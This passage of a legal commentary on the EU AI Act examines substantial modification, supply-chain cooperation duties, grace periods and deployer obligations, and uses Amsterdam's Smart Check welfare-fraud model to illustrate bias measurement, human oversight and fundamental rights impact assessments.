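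Recital 128 covers any change that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system, whereas under the article the change must actually affect compliance. The article prevails, so a new operating system that leaves the marker's results and safeguards intact is not a substantial modification. Under both the recital and Article 43(4), changes to a system that keeps learning after release are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and assessed them at the start.

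A provider can therefore influence whether a later change counts as substantial by what it puts in its first assessment. If the training company plans to retrain the marker each summer on new papers of the same kind, and sets limits on how far its accuracy may vary, the retraining will normally be routine. If it assessed the marker only for mathematics and then extends it to history essays, it has probably changed the marker's purpose. The Commission's Blue Guide to EU product rules, which Schnurr recommends as a model, does not require the provider to repeat tests on aspects that a substantial change leaves untouched.

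An update further up the supply chain can also affect how a system performs. Schnurr describes a hospital where one system scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses those scores to set alarm thresholds on the ward. The provider of the first system recalibrates it as planned, which is not a substantial modification, but the alarms may now work less well even though nobody has changed the alarm system. Similarly, if the Canadian developer updates the assistant, the exam marker may suddenly give harsher marks, and the training company, as provider, has to notice and deal with it.

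Some of these difficulties reflect a more basic objection, that the Act regulates a system throughout its life without stating what makes it the same system. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, finds an implicit answer in the Act for changes over time. The conformity assessment fixes the system's purpose and standard of performance, and a substantial modification makes it a new system. But the Act has no test for whether two systems in use at the same time are the same.

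This matters if the training company sells the marker to twelve schools and each adds its own marking scheme. If one school then finds that the marker penalises students who write in a second language, it is unclear whether the other eleven have the same system and must act on the finding. Ferrario proposes that two systems are the same if they have the same function and the same commitments on matters such as accuracy and fairness, and meet those commitments equally well. Taken strictly, this would make two schools' copies different systems as soon as one became slightly more accurate.

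The best reply is that the law does not need a theory of identity. An authority needs to know whether the evidence from the first assessment still shows that the system complies, and the definition in Article 3(23) comes close to that test. Evidence from one school is likewise useful for another to the extent that their software, settings and students are alike. This reply is convincing for a system that someone has assessed, but it fails for the general-purpose assistant because, as Schnurr points out, there is no initial assessment to compare the changed system with.

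### What the original developer still owes

Once the training company becomes the provider of the marker, the developer no longer counts as its provider. Under Article 25(2), the developer must still cooperate closely, supply the necessary information and give the technical access that the new provider can reasonably expect. The Omnibus made this more specific. According to the official text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, the developer must, where relevant:

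- provide technical documentation that is sufficient to assess compliance
- disclose known limitations and failure modes
- give targeted access, including for testing and validation

None of the Omnibus's 47 recitals explains this change, so recital 86 of the original Act remains the only explanation. The duty also depends on the developer knowing about the new provider. Schnurr notes that the Act does not seem to require the training company to tell the developer.

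A developer can avoid the duty to help by clearly specifying that nobody is to change its system into a high-risk one. The exemption begins "This paragraph shall not apply". Taken literally, those words would also cancel the sentence that ends the developer's role as provider. A developer that had forbidden exam marking would then be responsible for a marker that someone else built against its wishes. Recital 86 properly settles the article's meaning and avoids this result by tying the exclusion only to the duty to help. The end of the exemption supports the same reading, since it mentions only cooperation and documentation.

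The exemption makes sense only when someone changes a system's purpose. If the developer's system was already high-risk and the distributor only rebrands it, the developer has to help, because nobody has changed it into a high-risk system.

The draft guidelines would remove most of the duty to cooperate for developers of general-purpose assistants. To keep its assistant out of the high-risk category, the developer would have to exclude high-risk uses clearly in all its materials, and that exclusion will usually free it from helping the training company. The duty would mainly affect makers of narrower systems, such as a grammar checker, who did not think to mention high-risk uses. A training company that ignores the exclusion still becomes the provider and must assess the marker without the developer's help.

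Under recital 85, providers of general-purpose systems should "closely cooperate" with the providers of high-risk systems built on them, and with the authorities, unless the Act provides otherwise. No article contains this duty in full. Article 25(2) requires the original provider to cooperate, but exempts one that has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk system. Article 53(1)(b) requires documentation only from providers of general-purpose models, which are components of systems such as the assistant. The Council's negotiating position of December 2022 included an article obliging providers of general-purpose systems to cooperate in this way. The final Act has rules on general-purpose models instead, and recital 85 looks like a remnant of the earlier approach.

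The training company therefore cannot enforce recital 85. Where Article 25(2) applies, the company can use the recital to argue for a generous reading of "necessary information", but the recital cannot override the exemption because of its own reservation.

### Suppliers of components

Article 25(4) may give the training company a better claim. Under it, the provider of a high-risk system and anyone who supplies a system, tool, service, component or process for that system must agree in writing on the information and help the provider needs. The Omnibus added AI models to this list. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* that, by March 2026, officials in Parliament had provisionally agreed to extend the cooperation duties to providers of general-purpose models.

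This paragraph has no exemption for a supplier that has ruled out high-risk use. Schnurr and the companion paper on modification leave open what happens when a developer falls under both paragraphs, as it could if the training company builds the assistant into a larger marking platform. As worded, the exemption covers only Article 25(2), so the developer would still have to sign an agreement. In practice, a training company that is breaking the developer's terms of use is in a poor position to demand one.

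Recital 88 adds that suppliers should not have to compromise their intellectual property or trade secrets. Article 25(5) protects such secrets only in relation to paragraphs 2 and 3, although the rule on written agreements is in paragraph 4. This is probably a numbering error, because paragraph 3 does not require anyone to share information, but the 2026 amendment did not correct it. A court could still protect suppliers' secrets, as the recital intends, by holding that information is not "necessary" if the provider can comply without it.

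Suppliers of free and open-source tools and components do not need to sign anything. If the training company uses an open-source program to straighten scanned exam papers, its developers have no duties to the company. Recital 89 encourages them to publish model cards and data sheets, which are short standard descriptions of a model or data set. The exemption does not cover general-purpose models, even when anyone may download them. It also does not cover free online services that are not open source, such as a search engine that the marker queries while running. Schnurr points out that the operator of such a service may not know that a high-risk system is using it.

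Recital 90 and Article 25(4) allow the Commission, through its AI Office, to recommend model contract terms to make these agreements easier. The terms would be voluntary and free of charge. They could help a small training company that has little chance of negotiating its own terms with a large developer, but only if developers accept them.

### Systems already on the market

The grace period in Article 111(2) covers the exam marker if the training company lawfully sells the first copy before 2 December 2027 and does not significantly change the design afterwards. The 2030 deadline still applies if the marker is intended for state schools that count as public authorities.

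Recital 39 of the Omnibus is inconsistent about how much the design may change. One sentence requires it to remain "unchanged", but under another only a "significant change" ends the grace period. Article 111(2) uses the word "significant", so correcting a spelling mistake in the menu does not end the grace period. Recital 177 of the AI Act treats a significant change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. This only partly clarifies the term, because the test for a substantial modification starts from what the provider planned in its first conformity assessment, and an older marker may never have had one. The training company would do well to record before the deadline what the marker does, how accurate it is and which updates it expects.

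If another company turns a 2025 assistant into an exam marker in 2028, the marker is a new high-risk system and has no grace period, even though the assistant is older. A marker sold before the deadline can also lose the grace period if the assistant's developer replaces the underlying model, since that may well be a significant change in design. The training company should therefore find out before December 2027 how long the developer will keep the current version available.

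## A city screening benefit applications: what the user must do

Between 2019 and 2023, Amsterdam developed and tested Smart Check, a model that selected welfare applications for investigation. The city later gave journalists several versions of the model and ran their tests on data that privacy law prevented it from sharing. Lighthouse Reports, the non-profit newsroom that led the reporting, published its analysis as *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. Its story with MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw is available from the Pulitzer Center as *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

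Amsterdam's Smart Check project predates the duties in the AI Act, so the city did not breach them. The project is still a useful test of recitals 91 to 96, because the city voluntarily did much of what they now call for. Under the Act, Smart Check would probably be high-risk, because the city used it in deciding on public benefits and it profiled applicants.

The city would be both provider and deployer. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) leaves open whether the Act covers systems that AI companies build and use only internally. The Act more clearly covers a finished screening model, because Article 3(11) defines putting into service to include supplying a system "for own use". Calling the project a pilot would not have helped much, because Article 2(8) exempts testing before release but not testing in real-world conditions. Article 60 allows such tests only under conditions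 that normally include the informed consent of the people involved, and someone who depends on the city for an income may not feel free to refuse.

### How the city built the model

Before Smart Check, a caseworker reviewed each application and sent suspicious ones to investigators, who could request bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. According to a city policy adviser, more than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing. The city wanted the model to do this first review, flag fewer people and find a higher share of real errors.

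The city trained the model on 3,400 earlier investigations. Smart Check calculated a risk score from 15 data points, such as previous benefits, assets and the number of registered addresses, and flagged every application that scored above 0.56. The city left out gender, nationality, age and postcode. It chose an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model that shows how much each data point contributed to the score.

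The training data reflected caseworkers' earlier choices about whom to investigate, including any prejudice in those choices. The data also contained far too many suspicious cases. More than half were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people.

### Four measures of bias

Lighthouse Reports compared the original model's results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants.

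| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants whom the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants whom it flagged wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of applicants with nothing to investigate whom it flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures, and Dutch applicants did worse on the last. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be investigated needlessly on that measure, and about 70% more likely on the third.

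The city could not have equalised both. The second figure is the third multiplied by the share of applicants who have nothing to investigate, which the table implies was about 53% for Dutch and 40% for non-Dutch applicants. If the model wrongly flagged the same share of all Dutch and all non-Dutch applicants, a non-Dutch applicant with a correct application would still be more likely to be wrongly flagged than a Dutch one. Neither recital 96 nor Article 27 prescribes a measure of fairness, so a city has to decide which kind of unfairness matters most.

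To correct the bias, the city changed the weight of cases in the training data. Among applications with real problems, it gave less weight to those from people with a non-Western nationality and more to those from people with a Western nationality. It did the reverse among applications without problems. The original model had been almost twice as likely to wrongly flag non-Western applicants as Western ones, and this gap nearly disappeared. But the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew. The city had not looked at parenthood in its own bias analysis.

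### The live pilot

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model, and the bias reversed. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. The model also led to more investigations and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating.

Lighthouse Reports considers the threshold of 0.56 too low, which is unsurprising because the training data had a surplus of suspicious cases. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of flags, but the reversed bias is harder to explain. The published accounts also disagree about the set-up. Pulitzer Center says a human reviewed the same applications at the same time, while Lighthouse Reports found that the model had fully replaced the old process, so the city could no longer compare the two.

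Members of the team wanted about another year to refine the model, but in late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot. He later told the council that he would have found it very difficult to justify such a biased algorithm. The city estimated the cost at €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

### Monitoring and competent staff

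Recital 91 largely summarises Article 26. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. They must also keep the logs they control for at least six months, a minimum that only Article 26 specifies.

The recital omits the duty in Article 26(4) to ensure that input data are relevant and sufficiently representative, as far as the deployer controls them. *AVG Onderzoek* (Bagchi, 2025), a study of the ten largest Dutch cities for the digital rights organisation Bits of Freedom, gives the example of an algorithm that may reject someone who used to have too much wealth for benefits because the city has not recorded that this has changed.

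Under Article 26(5), if a deployer has reason to think that using a system as instructed endangers fundamental rights, it must suspend the system and inform the provider and the authorities. The pilot results would probably have triggered this duty. The team could then have kept working on old applications, but not on live ones until it had fixed the problem.

The city had also organised human oversight. According to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry on Smart Check, one employee checked each flag, a second investigated and a third decided on the benefit. Staff were trained not to trust the model too much. But as with the hiring tool, checking one file at a time could not reveal the bias against women, which the city found by comparing groups.

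Recital 91 includes "an adequate level of AI literacy" in the competence that staff need. At the time it was written, Article 4 required all providers and deployers to do their best to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. In 2026 the European Parliament and the Council of the European Union reduced this to a duty to support the development of AI literacy, and added that the duty does not require anyone to guarantee a specific level for any individual. Recital 8 in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* gives the burden on smaller firms as the main reason for the change.

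The city's overseers still need to understand the system. The words "this obligation" limit the relief to Article 4, and Article 26(2) still requires competent overseers. Recital 91 remains a good guide to what that competence means. The recital also covers staff who only carry out the instructions for use, but Article 26(2) does not mention them, so the city has only the weaker duty in Article 4 for those employees.

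### Notice to workers and applicants

Article 26(7) requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace, if the workers "will be subject to" its use. Smart Check assessed applicants, so it is doubtful whether the article covers the caseworkers whose task it took over. Recital 92 is broader in this respect, since it refers to information on the planned deployment of high-risk systems at the workplace. But it presents the duty as a fallback for when other laws on informing and consulting workers do not apply. The article contains no such condition, so an employer should not treat the duty as a fallback. Neither text gives workers a right to be consulted.

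Article 26(11) gives applicants a clearer right to be informed. When an Annex III system makes or helps make decisions about people, the deployer must tell them that they are subject to it. A public register entry like Amsterdam's does not do this, because few applicants will read it.

Recital 93 goes further than Article 26(11). It says the notice should include the system's intended purpose and the type of decisions it makes, and that the deployer should tell people about their right to an explanation. A court could plausibly read the purpose and type of decisions into the article, since applicants would learn very little from a notice that an unspecified AI system is involved. Telling people about the right to an explanation is an addition, as the article does not mention other rights. In practice, the GDPR already requires the city to tell applicants why it processes their data, and applicants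 have the right to an explanation under Article 86 whether or not the city mentions it.

Article 86 may still not help the people Smart Check harmed most directly. It applies to decisions that have legal effects or affect a person to a similar degree, and that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Someone the model wrongly flags may eventually receive the benefit, after a home visit and weeks without money. To get an explanation, that person would have to show that the decision to investigate was itself significant enough to qualify.

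### Police searches of recorded footage

Recitals 94 and 95 concern a different group of deployers, police forces that use AI to identify people in existing recordings. When the police search for a particular suspect or convicted person, Article 26(10) requires authorisation from a court or a comparable authority within 48 hours at the latest, except for the first identification of a potential suspect based on objective facts linked to the offence. Recital 95 mentions neither the authorisation nor the exception, but adds that searches should use "a closed data set of legally acquired video footage". Article 26(10) has no such rule, but it prohibits untargeted use, and the recital can help a court decide what counts as untargeted. Recital 94 only restates the limits that data protection law already sets for the police.

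### Who must assess the impact on fundamental rights

Article 27 requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a system listed in Annex III. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt. Public bodies must assess every other listed use, so Amsterdam would have to assess a hiring tool as well as a welfare model.

The duty extends to "private entities providing public services", which the article does not define. Recital 96 gives education, healthcare, social services, housing and the administration of justice as examples. A private school that marks final exams with AI therefore has to make an assessment, but an ordinary company that ranks job applicants does not.

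A bank that scores loan applicants must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, because Article 27 specifically names credit scoring, along with risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. The duty applies even though lending is not a public service. Recital 96 refers more loosely to "banking or insurance entities". Under the article, the duty depends on what the system is used for, so the same bank does not have to assess its hiring tool.

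### What the assessment contains

Article 27(1) lists six elements. For Smart Check, the city could have filled them in roughly as follows.

| Element | Smart Check |
|---|---|
| The process in which the deployer will use the system | First screening of welfare applications |
| Period and frequency of use | Every application during a pilot of a few months |
| People and groups likely to be affected | Applicants, with separate attention to women, migrants and parents |
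| Specific risks of harm to them | Needless investigations, home visits, late payments, discrimination |
| Human oversight | An employee checks each flag before an investigation starts |
| Measures if the risks materialise | A complaints procedure and a level of bias at which the city stops |

Recital 96 repeats most of this list. Neither text requires a deployer to give up a system whose risks it cannot control, but other law, such as the ban on discrimination, may.

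Under Article 27(2), a deployer may rely on its own earlier assessment of a similar case or on one made by the provider. The recital does not mention this option. Relying on an existing assessment is risky for a welfare model. Smart Check's bias changed between two sets of applicants in the same city, so an assessment from another city would have been unreliable.

The deployer must update the assessment when it considers that one of the elements has changed, which leaves much to its own judgement. The model's entry in the Algorithm Register shows how this can fail. Almost two years after the city stopped the pilot, the September 2025 version still described the model as fairer than the existing process and better than staff at selecting applications.

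The deployer must then notify the market surveillance authority of the results, but does not need its approval. Public authorities must also register their use of the system in the EU database, with a summary of the findings.

Much of this overlaps with the data protection impact assessment that the GDPR requires for high-risk processing. Amsterdam had made one for Smart Check, along with a separate human rights assessment. Where the two overlapped, the original Article 27(4) (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27*) required the new assessment to "complement" the data protection one, but it was unclear whether this meant one document or two. Since the Omnibus, a deployer may refer to the relevant parts of the data protection assessment or copy them into the new one. This saves work, but the new assessment must still cover all six elements.

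Article 27(3) requires deployers to submit their results on a template from the AI Office. Regulia's *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA)*, a software vendor's guide written before the high-risk rules were postponed, noted that the Office had not published one. The Omnibus still requires the Office to develop the template, but the Office does not appear to have done so yet. Meanwhile, deployers can prepare the content listed in Article 27(1).

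### How consulting affected groups became optional

Parliament's negotiating position of June 2023 gave affected groups a much stronger role. Deployers would have had to involve representatives of these groups as far as possible, along with bodies such as equality authorities, and allow six weeks for a response. Small and medium-sized firms would have been exempt. A deployer that could not draw up a plan to reduce the risks would not have been allowed to use the system.

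The final Article 27 contains none of this. Consultation remains only in recital 96, in weaker wording than the recitals' usual "should". Where appropriate, deployers "could involve relevant stakeholders", such as representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations.

From autumn 2021, Amsterdam consulted the Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, on its plans. The committee's comments led the city to use fewer variables and drop age. In March 2022 the committee nevertheless called for an end to the project, arguing that it affected fundamental rights and was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city continued the project, and Parliament's text would not have prevented this, since it provided for consultation but gave those consulted no veto.

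The GDPR also makes the loss smaller than it seems. Article 35(9) requires organisations carrying out a data protection impact assessment to seek the views of the people concerned, where appropriate. A city whose welfare model processes personal data on every applicant would need a good reason not to consult them.

Member states might also demand more than Article 27 requires. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that the article sets only a minimum and that national authorities may examine a system more rigorously before using it. This argument is convincing for a city's decisions about its own systems. It is less certain that a member state could impose extra assessments on private lenders, because under recital 1 the Act prevents national restrictions on the use of AI unless it explicitly authorises them.

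### A form to fill in, or a safeguard

The main criticism of the assessment is that deployers assess themselves by questionnaire and need no one's approval. Existing practice gives some grounds for concern. Bagchi found that Dutch cities had not always assessed the impact of their algorithms, and that some of their assessments were too limited. In *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights reported on interviews with providers and deployers in fields including employment, education and public benefits. Many interviewees knew how to deal with data protection and, to some extent, discrimination, but had no systematic way of assessing effects on other rights. They also relied heavily on human oversight to reduce risks.

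Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam informally, has a more fundamental objection. He thinks the city used every tool that experts on responsible AI recommend and still went ahead with an idea that was bad because nobody should judge people by data on how others behaved in the past. An assessment under Article 27 would not have settled this, because it starts from a system the deployer already plans to use, and whether to use one at all is a political decision. Amsterdam's city council learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to begin.

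The assessment is useful because a city that never looks for harm is unlikely to find it. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and the French social security agency CNAF had never audited its model for bias. Amsterdam had decided in advance what it would count as unfair, so it could recognise the failure within months. However, its assessments before the pilot did not predict the reversed bias, which the live results revealed. An assessment is therefore most useful if it commits the deployer to measuring specific harms during use and to stopping at a defined point, which Article 27(1)(f) permits but does not expressly require.

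Article 27 also does not require a comparison with the process that the AI system would replace. Amsterdam tested its caseworkers and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch applicants more often than others. After the pilot, it went back to relying on caseworkers. The city acknowledged in a draft letter to the council (Gemeente Amsterdam, *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*) that it could not prevent human bias. It planned to add random checks to those that staff make on suspicion, to find out how much bias affects whom they investigate.
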